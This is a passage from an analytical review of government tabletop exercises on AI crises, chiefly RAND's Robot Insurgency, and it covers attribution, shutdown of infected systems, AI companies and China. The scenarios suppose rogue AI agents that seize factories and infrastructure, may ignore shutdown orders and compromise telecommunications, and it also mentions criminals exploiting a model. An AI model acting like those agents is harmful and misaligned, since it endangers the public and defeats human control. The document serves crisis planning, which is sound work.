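The table helps readers weigh the findings. A concern that came up in all four runs also came up among the eleven officials. A concern that came up in one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts, but Smith and colleagues do not say which runs those were.

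### Two turns in two hours

Each player takes a seat on the Principals Committee and does what RAND calls light role-play. The player represents the office's interests and responsibilities, but may go beyond them and need not imitate anyone who has held the office. An analyst in the Treasury seat can therefore raise a point about drones. This produces more ideas, which suits an exploratory exercise. It probably also makes agreement easier than it would be among real departments, which have budgets and powers to defend.

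A facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor can stay in character while interrupting a speech, asking the State Department for its view or demanding a recommendation for the President.

Turn 1 opens with a briefing from a subject-matter expert, who draws on fictional intelligence reports and public information. The players hear about the 26 deaths in Los Angeles and similar attacks abroad, but nobody can tell them who is responsible. After they question the expert, the facilitator takes them through their objectives, options and the likely consequences. They have to decide how to act without knowing who the attacker is, how to respond to the attack and how to prevent another.

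The players' fictional staffs present courses of action, and in the story the government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems. Supplying these options saves time, but if a group then debates a shutdown, the organisers cannot treat the idea as the players' own. The players' objections to the options are better evidence of their thinking.

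In turn 2, the expert confirms that the rogue AI agents were responsible. The agents are now damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the President again and then review their turn 1 recommendations. In at least two of the four runs, the players also did some backcasting.

Smith and colleagues give no timetable for the two hours, but the Cabinet Office has a rule of thumb for stress tests, its name for more adversarial exercises. A fifth of each turn goes to the opening events, three fifths to the players' response and challenges to it, and a fifth to drawing the results together. Two 55-minute turns would therefore include 66 minutes of discussion, or five and a half minutes for each of twelve players, less whatever the facilitator uses. If the expert overruns by ten minutes, the players lose 15% of their time.

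Other organisers ask for much more time and preparation. *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* (Alkire, Lingel and Hanser, 2018) describes an earlier RAND tabletop exercise that has 12 to 24 participants and takes one or two days, after a separate preparation session. The British annexes published as *Exercising Best Practice* (2024) contain a four-hour sample exercise that resembles Robot Insurgency in outline. In it, an organisation loses its computer systems in turn 1 and the use of its office a day later. In the accompanying sample planning timetable, players receive a briefing pack one to two weeks ahead and attend a briefing and rehearsal in the final week.

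RAND asks for no preparation, understandably, since a deputy secretary may give up two hours but not two days. But the Cabinet Office warns that players who arrive unprepared spend part of the exercise working out their role, and a two-hour session leaves little time for that. A single page for each seat, listing what the office controls and whom it can call, would take five minutes to read and probably save most of that time.

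### Who did it

Every group debated who was behind the attack, and the response they wanted depended largely on the answer. If it was China, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread. The players concluded that they would have to choose between mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait and seeking its close help with a shared emergency.

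This is the strongest finding of the four runs, partly because it does not depend much on who played, and anyone can check the reasoning by working through the three cases. It does depend on the scenario, in which China is both a suspect and an indispensable partner. If the main suspect had been a smaller state, the government could perhaps have prepared to fight it while asking China for help.

Attribution was thus a decision bottleneck, a point at which a response stalls because a fact, a judgement or an approval is missing. Waiting was also risky, because all four groups feared further attacks within days. Players said that not knowing whether more would come would push them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Uncertainty therefore made it tempting to strike quickly, even though it was unwise to choose an enemy without knowing who was responsible.

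One way out was to look for no-regret actions, measures worth taking whichever explanation proved true. The players named these:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- making plans to neutralise robots, drones and driverless vehicles that might be dangerous.

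"No-regret" here means that the action does not depend on who attacked, but it can still do harm. A data centre that the government cuts off may hold a hospital's records as well as the attacker's software, so somebody has to know which centres to isolate and what else runs in them. Stronger defences take longer to build than the week between the two turns. The third measure is only a plan, which a government could write before any attack.

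Several players in each run also wanted the government to invest in analysing AI-enabled attacks and identifying their source quickly. They wanted to know who owned or had built the attacking agents, and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players this ability in future runs. This would show whether faster attribution leads to a faster decision or whether players who know the culprit just argue about the response instead.

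### Which machines to switch off

The attack came through what engineers call cyber-physical systems, machines and installations that computers control, from delivery robots to water pumps. All four groups wanted to shut down the ones that might be infected. They soon found that they did not know which such systems were in use in the United States, which were most at risk, or how to stop one kind without stopping them all. This is a capability gap, in which the government lacks the people, tools or information for an action. (Whether any office has the legal power to order a shutdown is a separate problem.)

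The players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Without one, they started with the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors. A sector such as energy is too broad for this purpose, because an order has to name a particular plant or control system. Somebody also has to know what will fail when it goes offline, so players asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of each emergency measure.

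Smith and colleagues do not list Homeland Security among the departments from which they invited players, although some of the former officials may have worked there. Someone who protects power and water systems might have quickly answered a few of these questions, or confirmed that nobody could. The finding therefore shows only that people in the other national security departments did not know the answers. A commissioning office can check with a few telephone calls whether the answers exist somewhere in the government.

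Much of the missing knowledge is outside government. Many players pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in private companies. The people who could examine a captured copy of the attacking AI mostly work there, and only the owners and operators of the affected networks can see what the agents are doing in them. Some players wanted the government to build its own team for rapid analysis, while others preferred a standing arrangement with AI companies that it could activate in a crisis. A shutdown would also need the cooperation of the firms that make, sell and run the robots. Many of the robots may be imported, so some of those firms could be abroad.

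Even with willing companies, a machine under an attacker's control might ignore an order to stop, so some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the product. In two runs, players worried during backcasting about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. The report does not go into detail, but a switch that lets an official remotely stop every robot in a city would be an obvious target for the next attacker, and a future government might misuse it.

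### An opponent that does not answer

The rogue agents in turn 2 never communicate, so players had to guess at their goals. They asked for a better understanding of what might motivate such a system and how to talk to it. Every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area, presumably along with much of the infrastructure the players hoped to save. Players also wanted rules of engagement (instructions on when and how forces may act) for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

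All four groups expected the agents to have damaged critical infrastructure so badly that the country might need to fall back on separate backup systems, for example in finance, food and health care. Players in one group realised that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications too. The committee's other recommendations required it to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society, and it could no longer trust the networks it would use to do this. These players asked for secure communications that would work independently of ordinary networks. Only this group thought of the problem, but its argument seems sound.

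Every group considered international cooperation vital, including with China. The players thought Washington should set up a discreet back channel to Beijing about rogue AI long before it was needed. They also wanted diplomatic plans that could start within days. But they feared that China or another state might exploit the crisis, and they asked for options to deter that. The committee would be warning Beijing and asking for its help in the same week, which is a good reason to agree beforehand who speaks for each side.

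Isolating suspect data centres, one of the no-regret actions, also conflicts with developing AI-enabled defences. In each run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require such defences, and they wanted a playbook for developing them during an attack. That work needs data centres, so a usable plan would have to specify in advance which ones the defenders need and how to keep them from being compromised.

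The sharpest disagreement was over what the public should do. The two groups that discussed this mainly wanted to prevent panic in turn 1, and in turn 2 they considered how people might protect themselves. Some players thought the threat was large enough to justify something like civil defence, with citizens destroying robots or other machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither group settled the question, though both agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public. That plan would have to include a decision on whether to tell people to stay indoors or to disable machines such as delivery robots.

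Many players concluded that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn. The scenario's writers had decided how far the agents had spread, so this conclusion is weak evidence of how hard a real outbreak would be to contain. It does help explain why the players put so much weight on preparation. Smith and colleagues report much more about what the groups wanted to know than about what they decided. They do not report what each group advised the President in turn 1, or how the players later judged that advice.

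### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker attends each session and records the issues central to the discussion, the capabilities players wish they had, and the playbooks they wish had been prepared in advance. Notetakers also record needs that players imply but don't state. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes, compare them across the runs and sort the material under the same three headings.

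Suppose a player in the Commerce seat asks whether the government can ground delivery drones without stopping medical ones, and nobody knows. The analysts can record a key issue: what options exist for shutting down particular systems. Somebody could research that now. The analysts can also record a missing capability, the means to shut down selected systems with the companies involved. They can record a missing playbook too, which would set out who orders the shutdown, in what sequence the systems go off and how essential services continue.

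Smith and colleagues arrive in this way at seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, some of which overlap. Shutting down or unplugging systems appears in two of the key issues, one capability and one playbook, and attribution and China also recur under several headings. The repetition helps a planner see what research, equipment and paperwork a single problem requires, but it makes the number of headings a misleading measure of how much the players found.

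Needs that analysts inferred call for more caution than needs that players stated, because they are partly the analyst's idea. For example, if players argue for ten minutes about reaching a company, an analyst may conclude that they needed a secure phone line even though no player said so. Robot Insurgency does not mark which findings players stated and which analysts inferred, and it does not describe having two people sort the same notes independently as a check. Its summary also attributes the call for secure communications to "many participants", whereas the detailed account traces it to one run.

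The notetaker could solve most of this with a few marks in the margin. For each point, they can record the turn, whether the speaker is an official or an analyst, and whether the speaker stated the need, only implied it, or asked a question that nobody answered. Readers of the final report could then learn, for example, that officials in two runs asked for a back channel. This would take little effort and, if the groups are large enough, protect the players' anonymity as well as the present format does.

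*Exercising Best Practice* includes a form that separates observation from interpretation. After the exercise, every participant fills in three columns: what they observed, what they conclude from it, and what they recommend changing. In the worked example, the observation is that staff could not be redeployed on the second and third days of an attack. The conclusion is that the organisation lacked a robust emergency communication system that all staff could use, and the recommendation is to extend the existing system. A reader who doubts the recommendation can go back to the observation and draw another conclusion.

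For exercises that test decisions, the *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends a different record. It covers who made each decision, what they decided, what triggered the decision, how the group reached it and what resulted. If RAND's notetakers had published such a record, readers could see whether a group that suspected China ever changed its mind, and why. Girven mentions "moments of hesitation" among the data from the RAND runs. Noting the time of each decision would show how long the hesitation lasted.

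CISA also asks evaluators to look for the root cause of each problem, which is good advice for AI exercises. If an evaluator records that "players did not know which systems to shut down," the cause could be that nobody has an inventory, that a company has one the government cannot obtain, or that an official who was not in the room has it. Creating an inventory takes years of work, obtaining one from a company takes an agreement with companies, and reaching the right official takes a better contact list.

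The next step in CISA's method, comparing what players said with existing plans, is harder to apply to Robot Insurgency because one of the main complaints was that no suitable plan existed. It would still be worth comparing the players' ideas with plans for ordinary cyberattacks and power failures, which may already contain parts of the playbooks on the wish list.

Players can help with the analysis before they leave. CISA recommends a "hot wash", a short discussion immediately after play in which participants say whether the exercise met its objectives, what the main gaps were and what should happen next. Notetakers can also use it to clear up anything they missed. The organisers then hold their own meeting, in which each gives three strengths and three weaknesses. RAND's look back at turn 1 covers the players' advice, not the exercise, and the two are easy to confuse when time is short.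 A player who says "we should have called the company sooner" is commenting on the response, while one who says "we never had a chance to call the company" may be commenting on the script.

The written report should follow while people still remember the session. The planning timetable in *Exercising Best Practice* allows one to two weeks for this. RAND published its report in October 2025, some months after the last run, because the team combined four sessions and had the text peer reviewed. A commissioning office can ask for two pages of provisional findings within two weeks and a full report once there are several runs to compare.

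### Common faults and what to do about them

Official handbooks on emergency exercises are the best source on what goes wrong during a session. They include the CISA and Cabinet Office guides and the US government's general exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). The programme is still running, and the government requested public comments on its documentation in the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The handbooks contain more on avoiding faults than on spotting them, so the signs in the second column and some of the practical details in the third are partly a matter of judgement.

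| Fault | How it shows | Remedy | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facilitator dominates | Players address the facilitator instead of one another, and most ideas in the notes are the facilitator's | Listen and summarise; share the work with a co-facilitator | CISA |
| A strong personality takes over | Two or three names fill the notes | Call on the silent seats by role, and ask them before the loudest player speaks | CISA |
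| Side conversations start | The notetaker has to choose which one to follow | Seat players in a U shape and bring the side point to the whole table | CISA; *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* |
| Notetakers influence the play | A proposal first comes up in a notetaker's question | Pass all players' questions to the facilitator | CISA |
| Notes are too long | A full record of one speech, then a gap | Write down points that bear on the objectives | CISA |
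| Players stop believing the story | Jokes, or arguments about whether it could happen | Have colleagues criticise the scenario before the session | Cabinet Office |
| Players answer an easier question | A long talk on AI regulation when the President needs advice tonight | Repeat the question and ask for a recommendation | Cabinet Office |
| Players assume things will go well | "The company will switch it off", and nobody asks how | Give one person the job of challenging each proposal | Cabinet Office |
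| Observers begin to play | Advice comes from people without a seat | Brief observers on their role beforehand | Cabinet Office |

RAND's format makes some of these faults more likely because the facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor, and so has authority both as the person running the session and as the official who chairs the fictional meeting. If the Advisor remarks that this looks like China, several players may take it as a hint from the organisers. The facilitator should avoid giving opinions on anything the exercise is meant to explore, and should let the expert introduce all new facts.

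Players are also more likely to disbelieve a robot insurgency than a flood. The Cabinet Office asks for a scenario sensible enough that players do not dispute it, not for perfect realism. A facilitator can ask doubters to accept the premise until the end, then set aside five minutes for their objections. Those objections belong in the notes. If three technical experts independently say that the agents could not have seized a factory in a week, the writers need to know before the next run.

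Planners of ordinary emergency exercises worry most about optimism, since staff like to believe their plans will work. In Robot Insurgency, pessimism seems at least as likely. Players who decide that the agents are everywhere and unstoppable have no reason to look for partial measures. The person who challenges the proposals should also challenge players who give up, by asking which hospital the group would save first or what the agents still need from people.

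CISA advises taking detailed notes but warns, on the same page of its handbook, that lengthy writing makes people miss what players say next. One person probably cannot both take detailed notes and keep up with the discussion. With two notetakers, one can record decisions and the other unanswered questions. Filming would produce a complete record, but the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* advises against it because it may inhibit discussion, and serving officials have more reason than most to be careful on camera.

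The same doctrine recommends a walkthrough before the session, attended by the exercise director, the facilitators and the notetakers. For a two-hour exercise, half an hour is enough. The expert can rehearse and time the briefing, the notetakers can learn which arguments matter, and the team can agree on how to answer questions players might ask, such as whether the AI has a name.

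## What other United States exercises found

Robot Insurgency begins with an attack by an unknown enemy. RAND has also published results from exercises on an AI race with China, a pandemic, political unrest and economic disruption. Comparing the exercises helps to show which problems are specific to one scenario and which a government might face in almost any AI crisis.

### Two Moonshots

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times, and nobody attacks anyone in the scenario. In turn 1, players learn of China's $200 billion, twelve-month programme. In turn 2, the US company claims to have reached AGI because it has passed a performance threshold, and it asks for direct government support. The summary by Predd and colleagues does not give the number of players or how many of them were officials. With RAND's usual 10 to 16 players per run, six runs would have had between 60 and 96 players.

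Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true. The Chinese timetable implies that AGI is at most a year away, and the US company says that AGI has arrived. Neither claim is easy to check, because intelligence about a decision to spend money reveals little about whether the spending will work, and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. The players therefore stressed that the government needs an understanding of advanced AI work at home and abroad, and people who can assess it.

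Two imaginary advisers show how a player's definition of AGI could affect the time that seemed available, and so the advice.

One adviser takes AGI to mean software that does most office work as well as a person. This adviser expects that after the company announces such a system, employers and armed forces will need years to put it to use, while rivals build their own. On this view, a few months' lead matters, but the country that is behind can catch up. There is also time for agencies to write assessments, committees to reconcile them and Congress to vote on funding.

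The other adviser takes AGI to mean a system that can soon improve itself far beyond human ability. On that definition, others have perhaps a few months after the announcement before it may be impossible to catch the leader. A six-month review would finish too late, so this adviser is willing to act on less evidence and consult fewer people.

The advisers disagree about whether developing AGI first would bring an advantage. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected this first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by "short-circuiting" its traditional processes. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI development but make relations with China less stable. Stability here means that neither side thinks it would gain by striking first, even in a crisis.

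Whether a lead lasts depends on how quickly the system improves, how easily a rival can copy or steal it, and how fast a country can use it. Two players might agree on all of this and still define "AGI" differently, so the discussion should not depend so much on a definition. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI lead would last and what long-term advantages it would bring. A facilitator could ask the group that question without using the term.

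Bypassing the normal process adds to the usual risks of haste because it leaves out the people most likely to question whether the hurry is justified. Officials who believe in first-mover advantage may still have reason not to speed up. If the company's claim in turn 2 is true, the United States is already ahead, and protecting the model from theft may be more urgent than building the next one. If the claim is false, the government would be risking a confrontation with China by acting on a sales pitch.

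Players disagreed most deeply about which danger to prioritize. Some considered falling behind China more pressing than threats to humanity, and recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up American work. Others put safety first and were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an entente, an understanding between rivals that falls short of an alliance.

Each side can point to a serious risk in the other's approach. If Beijing secretly broke an entente, the United States would lose its lead, and if both countries skipped safety tests in a race, even the winner could be harmed. But both sides need much of the same information. Officials need to know how far a Chinese programme has got whether they want to outpace it or negotiate limits on it. Better intelligence on foreign AI work is therefore close to a no-regret action, even though the players would use it for opposite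 purposes.

Two Moonshots cannot show whether China would accept an entente, because all the players are on the American side. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game that explores how states behave towards one another as AGI spreads.

Players also discussed what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A new power station usually takes more than a year to build, so looser energy rules would probably do little to counter a Chinese programme due to finish within a year. Data could reach a company in weeks, but once the company has trained a model on classified material, the government can't easily take the material back, and the model may reveal some of it to users or thieves.

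The players wanted a framework for how the government and the companies should deal with each other as AI grows more powerful. Turn 2 gives a good reason to have one early. A company that needs support may accept conditions, such as outside testing of its model, but officials who have to come up with the conditions that week may forget to ask for them.

### Viral Uplift

Shenk and colleagues report on ten runs with 119 players, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The summary does not give the number in each group, so the share of officials is unclear. In the scenario, an escaped AI-generated virus spreads while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The government has to deal with the outbreak and prevent a deliberate one.

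Much of the advice depended on whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Roughly, AI is a force multiplier if it helps people who already have expertise and facilities work faster, and a game changer if it enables something nobody could do before or lets people succeed who would otherwise have failed.

The answer also affects whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, a question that divided the players. If AI mainly helps groups that are already capable, the list of suspects stays fairly short and intelligence agencies can watch them. If it also helps beginners, the list becomes too long to watch, and it may be easier to control the model than to find every possible user.

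Neither approach covers every case. A company can restrict a model only while it controls access, so restrictions do little once the weights are public or if a hostile state has trained its own model. Watching suspects misses people no agency has heard of. A real government would surely do some of both, but it would still have to decide which to fund and staff first. A race involving both states and smaller groups provides examples in support of either approach.

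The players saw a conflict between security and scientific and commercial progress. During a pandemic, scientists may need capable biological models to develop vaccines and treatments, so a government that cut off access for everybody in the first week could slow its own response. It could keep access open for approved laboratories, but somebody would have to draw up a list of them before the outbreak.

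Another key issue was where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Suppose intelligence agencies report that a hostile state is trying to acquire a weapon like the escaped virus. The President could act during the attempt, once the state has the weapon, or only after it uses it. Acting early might prevent a second pandemic, but the evidence is weakest at that stage. The evidence would be much better after the weapon is used, but by then it would be too late to protect the victims.

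Deterrence also works only if the other side knows roughly what will trigger a response. It is less reliable against a small group with no territory or economy to threaten, and it can't prevent accidents, such as the first outbreak in this scenario. A threshold based on the number of deaths would trigger the same response to that accident as to an attack, but one based on intent would require the government to establish intent during a pandemic.

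Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Biological surveillance means routine monitoring for unusual disease, for instance through reports from hospitals and laboratories. The summary does not explain the ranking, but surveillance would appeal to a divided group because it is useful whether an outbreak comes from a state, a small group, a laboratory accident or nature. People could agree to pay for it without first settling whether AI is a game changer, and the government would be extending work that health agencies already do some of.

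The scenario probably influenced the ranking too. Players join after a virus has spread around the world, so earlier warning is the most obvious thing they lacked. If the exercise had begun with police arresting someone for misusing a model, the same players might have ranked intelligence work first. Surveillance cannot prevent a release, and by itself it provides little evidence of who was responsible. The players also wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence, which would help more with the race than with the outbreak.

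Despite that reservation, surveillance looks like the easiest recommendation in the RAND series to defend, because it would let a government detect ordinary epidemics sooner even if it never faced an AI-generated virus.

### Cyberattacks, unrest and job losses

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions of RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. They faced a Chinese AI system that was closing off American access to Chinese networks, and many of them argued for aggressive steps such as sabotaging it. In July 2026, the Washington think tank CSIS held *Red Kraken*, an exercise in which serving members of two House committees played the United States against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent adapted by moving its attacks towards targets the members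 had left undefended.

RAND also examined a less direct attack in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' grievances about AI, including lost jobs and doubts about safety, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as government policymakers.

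Players in Societal Warfare also struggled with attribution. In Robot Insurgency, everybody could see an attack and wanted to know who was behind it. In Societal Warfare, players also had to work out what was happening. A crowd outside a data centre might be a lawful protest, a protest that foreign accounts had helped to enlarge, cover for sabotage, or all of these at once. The players had trouble deciding who was responsible and how to respond while their decision could still make a difference.

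Treating genuine protesters as foreign agents gives them a new reason to distrust the government, which helps the campaign. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because another data centre may be burned in the meantime. Before a crisis, officials could at least agree on separate responses to speech, covert foreign funding and violence, so that they can protect a building without first deciding whether the protesters are genuine.

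The players also noted that state and local officials may be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. RAND recommends naming a lead for campaigns that cross jurisdictions and clarifying who has the authority to respond. An organiser would have to seat a governor's adviser and a police chief alongside the federal players to find out how this gap between federal and state government would affect a real response.

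One of RAND's conclusions is that players found hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI firms, not because the messages are convincing. That may well be true, but a tabletop exercise can't establish it. Players can only give their opinion of how the public would react, and the scenario they received already had China exploiting this distrust. Surveys and studies of real influence campaigns would be better evidence.

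The danger develops more slowly in the economic games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, each using one of two scenarios, Economic Crisis or Business and Civil Society. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, while others led companies or civil society groups, specialised in AI policy or did research at think tanks. RAND lists no serving officials among them.

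In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining schemes, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. They also expected trouble with tax revenue. If a government raises half its revenue from taxes on wages and total wages fall by a fifth, it loses a tenth of its revenue just as more people need support, unless it collects more from other sources, such as company profits. But companies can move profits abroad, which is one reason RAND recommends international coordination on AI taxation.

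RAND also recommends emergency fiscal tools that lawmakers approve in advance and that take effect once job losses pass a set threshold. Lawmakers would then argue about the money before the crisis, which would remove a decision bottleneck. The threshold would be hard to write because employment statistics show job losses but usually not whether AI, a recession or a change in trade caused them. Lawmakers might do better to base it on the size and speed of the losses alone, since laid-off workers need the same help whatever the cause.

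Players found no easy answer to competition with China. Rapid adoption of AI might keep the United States level with China but worsen unrest at home, while slower adoption might protect workers but lose economic and geopolitical ground. The safety-first players in Two Moonshots faced a similar choice, though their reason for slowing down was the danger of the technology itself.

The games for business and civil society offer evidence about what people outside government might do, but cannot show how ready officials are. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, draw on five such RAND-designed exercises along with interviews and published research, and their summary doesn't show which conclusions came from the exercises. They recommend that large AI developers have a separate risk function and formal routes for raising concerns. Smaller firms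 that only use AI could begin with a responsible executive, an inventory of their AI systems and a way for people to override them. Major buyers, investors and insurers could reward safer developers, while employers, unions and community groups could plan for job losses and give the public credible information. The inventory would be especially useful to a government, since firms with up-to-date lists could have told the players in Robot Insurgency some of what they needed to know before a shutdown.

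### Which bottlenecks recur

The table compares the exercises by what players lacked. "Economic games" means the 26 games on economic and social effects. Some entries come from RAND's recommendations, which its analysts based on the play.

| What was missing | Where it came up | What players needed it for |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judgement of what an AI system can do | Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Robot Insurgency, economic games | To check a claim of AGI, judge how far AI adds to a biological threat, study a rogue agent, or avoid relying on companies' own reports |
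| An arrangement with AI companies | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare, economic games | To support a company, borrow its experts, prepare for a campaign against it, or restrain it |
| Attribution | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare | To choose between responses that suit different culprits |
| A settled approach to China | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, economic games | To decide when to compete, cooperate or slow down |
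| A way to shut down selected machines | Robot Insurgency | To stop dangerous systems and keep essential ones running |
| Early warning of disease | Viral Uplift | To detect an outbreak sooner |
| Safety nets and taxes that survive mass job losses | Economic games | To support displaced workers |
| Clear communication between federal and state officials | Societal Warfare | To respond where the campaign first appears |

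The need for technical judgement is the problem most likely to be general. Players needed it both when a company asked for money and when AI agents were seizing factories, two situations with little else in common. Officials also need somebody they trust to tell them what a model can do before they can sensibly decide whether to restrict it, finance its developer or negotiate about it with China. Girven names credible technical verification among the themes common to the six Two Moonshots runs.

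Almost as many exercises showed a need for an arrangement with AI companies, but the kind of arrangement differed. In Two Moonshots a company wants the government's help, while in Robot Insurgency the government needs help from the companies. In the economic games, players feared that a few AI firms might resist oversight and gain power rivalling that of governments. An office set up to win the companies' cooperation may be slow to compel them, so a government would probably need at least two offices, one that works with the companies every week and one that can investigate them.

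Attribution is a less general problem than it might seem from Robot Insurgency alone. It delays a response when someone has done harm and the culprit is unclear. In Two Moonshots the players know which country and which company they are dealing with, and in the economic games there may be no culprit, so tracing cyberattacks faster would do little to resolve either kind of crisis.

China's frequent appearance is weaker evidence because RAND wrote China into the scenarios. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese programme, and China runs the campaign in Societal Warfare. RAND could learn more by running one of these scenarios with a different rival and comparing the advice.

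Adding up the runs would overstate the evidence, because they are not all independent. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers another 26 games, from June 2025 to February 2026. They include scenarios on European energy and energy on the Korean peninsula, and others called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. The report on the economic games also covers Business and Civil Society, and the periods overlap, so some sessions may appear in both. The reports also share a method, and analysts who look for missing capabilities and playbooks in every scenario would probably find some even in a well-prepared government.

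Problems that arise in only one scenario can still be worth funding. The health department can improve disease surveillance without waiting for agreement about AGI, and the Treasury can study how falling wages would affect tax revenue. Problems that recur across scenarios are harder to assign because no single department is clearly responsible for them, so they are more likely to need a White House decision.

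Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players draft playbooks to criticise. A playbook for dealing with AI companies would be a good first one. RAND could give the same draft to one group playing Two Moonshots, where a company asks officials for money, and another playing Robot Insurgency, where officials need the company's engineers that night. It could then see whether the draft helped both groups.

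## What European and Canadian officials found

Officials in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Canada have held their own exercises and met some problems that hardly arise for American officials. In most of the American exercises, at least one leading AI company is based in the players' own country, so someone in the room can expect to reach its chief executive, which few other governments can count on.

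The three European sessions are good evidence of what officials think, because everyone who played was a senior official. That makes 45 to 60 officials in all, compared with 17 in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. When such a group reports that an agency lacks something, some of its members have probably met the gap at work. In their summary, though, Shamir and colleagues combine the three countries, so a reader cannot tell whether French officials found it harder than Dutch ones to act against a national company. (They also announce six dominant issues and then list seven.)

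### FlowGPT and its open rival

In the first turn, criminals are exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. FlowGPT is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and the players' government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, an equally capable competing model appears, with open weights and few safety constraints.

At first, the cabinet can press the developer to close suspicious accounts, hand over usage records or remove the functions that help criminals most, and can threaten to stop the funding if the developer refuses. These measures lose most of their value in the second turn, because criminals can run their own copies of the rival model. If the cabinet has already restricted FlowGPT, it may now be denying hospitals and businesses a tool for defending themselves while attackers use an equivalent one.

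The value of restricting FlowGPT depends largely on how capable its rival is, and the exercise assumes the two are equal. If the rival were six months behind, a restriction could give power companies and hospitals up to six months to repair their systems, and this benefit might outweigh the drawbacks. An organiser could rerun the exercise with a weaker rival to see whether officials would use the time.

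### Why the cabinets stalled

Players spent part of the session debating whether they had a national crisis. The police and the national cyber agency ordinarily handle attacks that take down a hospital's booking system or stop a town hall from paying its staff. AI increased the number and pace of such attacks, and nobody had agreed when the cabinet should get involved. Declaring a crisis usually brings money and emergency staff but also alarms the public, so ministers may have reasons to declare one early or late.

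The officials wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds beforehand. A usable threshold would rely on facts that somebody can check within hours, such as how many hospitals are turning ambulances away or whether the cyber agency has any response teams left to send. It should probably not require proof that the criminals used AI, because that might take weeks to find.

A national threshold would also have to fit the European procedure. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, led more than 5,000 participants from public bodies and industry through simulated attacks on rail and maritime networks. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026), this was the first test of the EU's updated crisis response Blueprint and of its Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private response teams. The scenario did not involve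 a jump in AI capability, so the exercise cannot show how well the procedure would work in that case. But a cabinet that defines a crisis without consulting the Blueprint may have to argue about two definitions during an emergency.

The second difficulty was political. Acting against FlowGPT's developer, a strategic asset, meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the economic cost. Some of the ministers who would have to approve the step might also have approved the company's funding. To them, waiting for better evidence would seem prudent almost regardless of how strong the existing evidence is. A government could reduce this problem by having the company's risks judged by an office that had no part in financing it.

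Public money can also help a government if it attaches conditions early enough. The officials wanted developers and the state to share information in a structured way, and Shamir and colleagues point to public funding and procurement as a way to achieve this. A grant agreement could require the developer to report serious misuse within a day and to give government testers access before each release. The American company in Two Moonshots is still asking for support, whereas the European cabinets join after the government has paid.

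The cabinets also had no trustworthy way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was. They relied on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might have been biased. This makes decisions hard, because it is fairly clear that suspending the model would eliminate jobs and anger customers, while the benefit depends on a capability that nobody outside the company has measured.

Several governments are building the capacity to make such measurements. France and Canada were among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany followed, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. The German National Security Council announced in June 2026 that it would launch an AI Security Institute, Grimm reports in *Getting frontier access*. On 30 June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security, which AISI, the British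 institute, lists among its publications. In the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Staff numbers do not show whether they could assess an unfamiliar model in the few days a crisis might allow.

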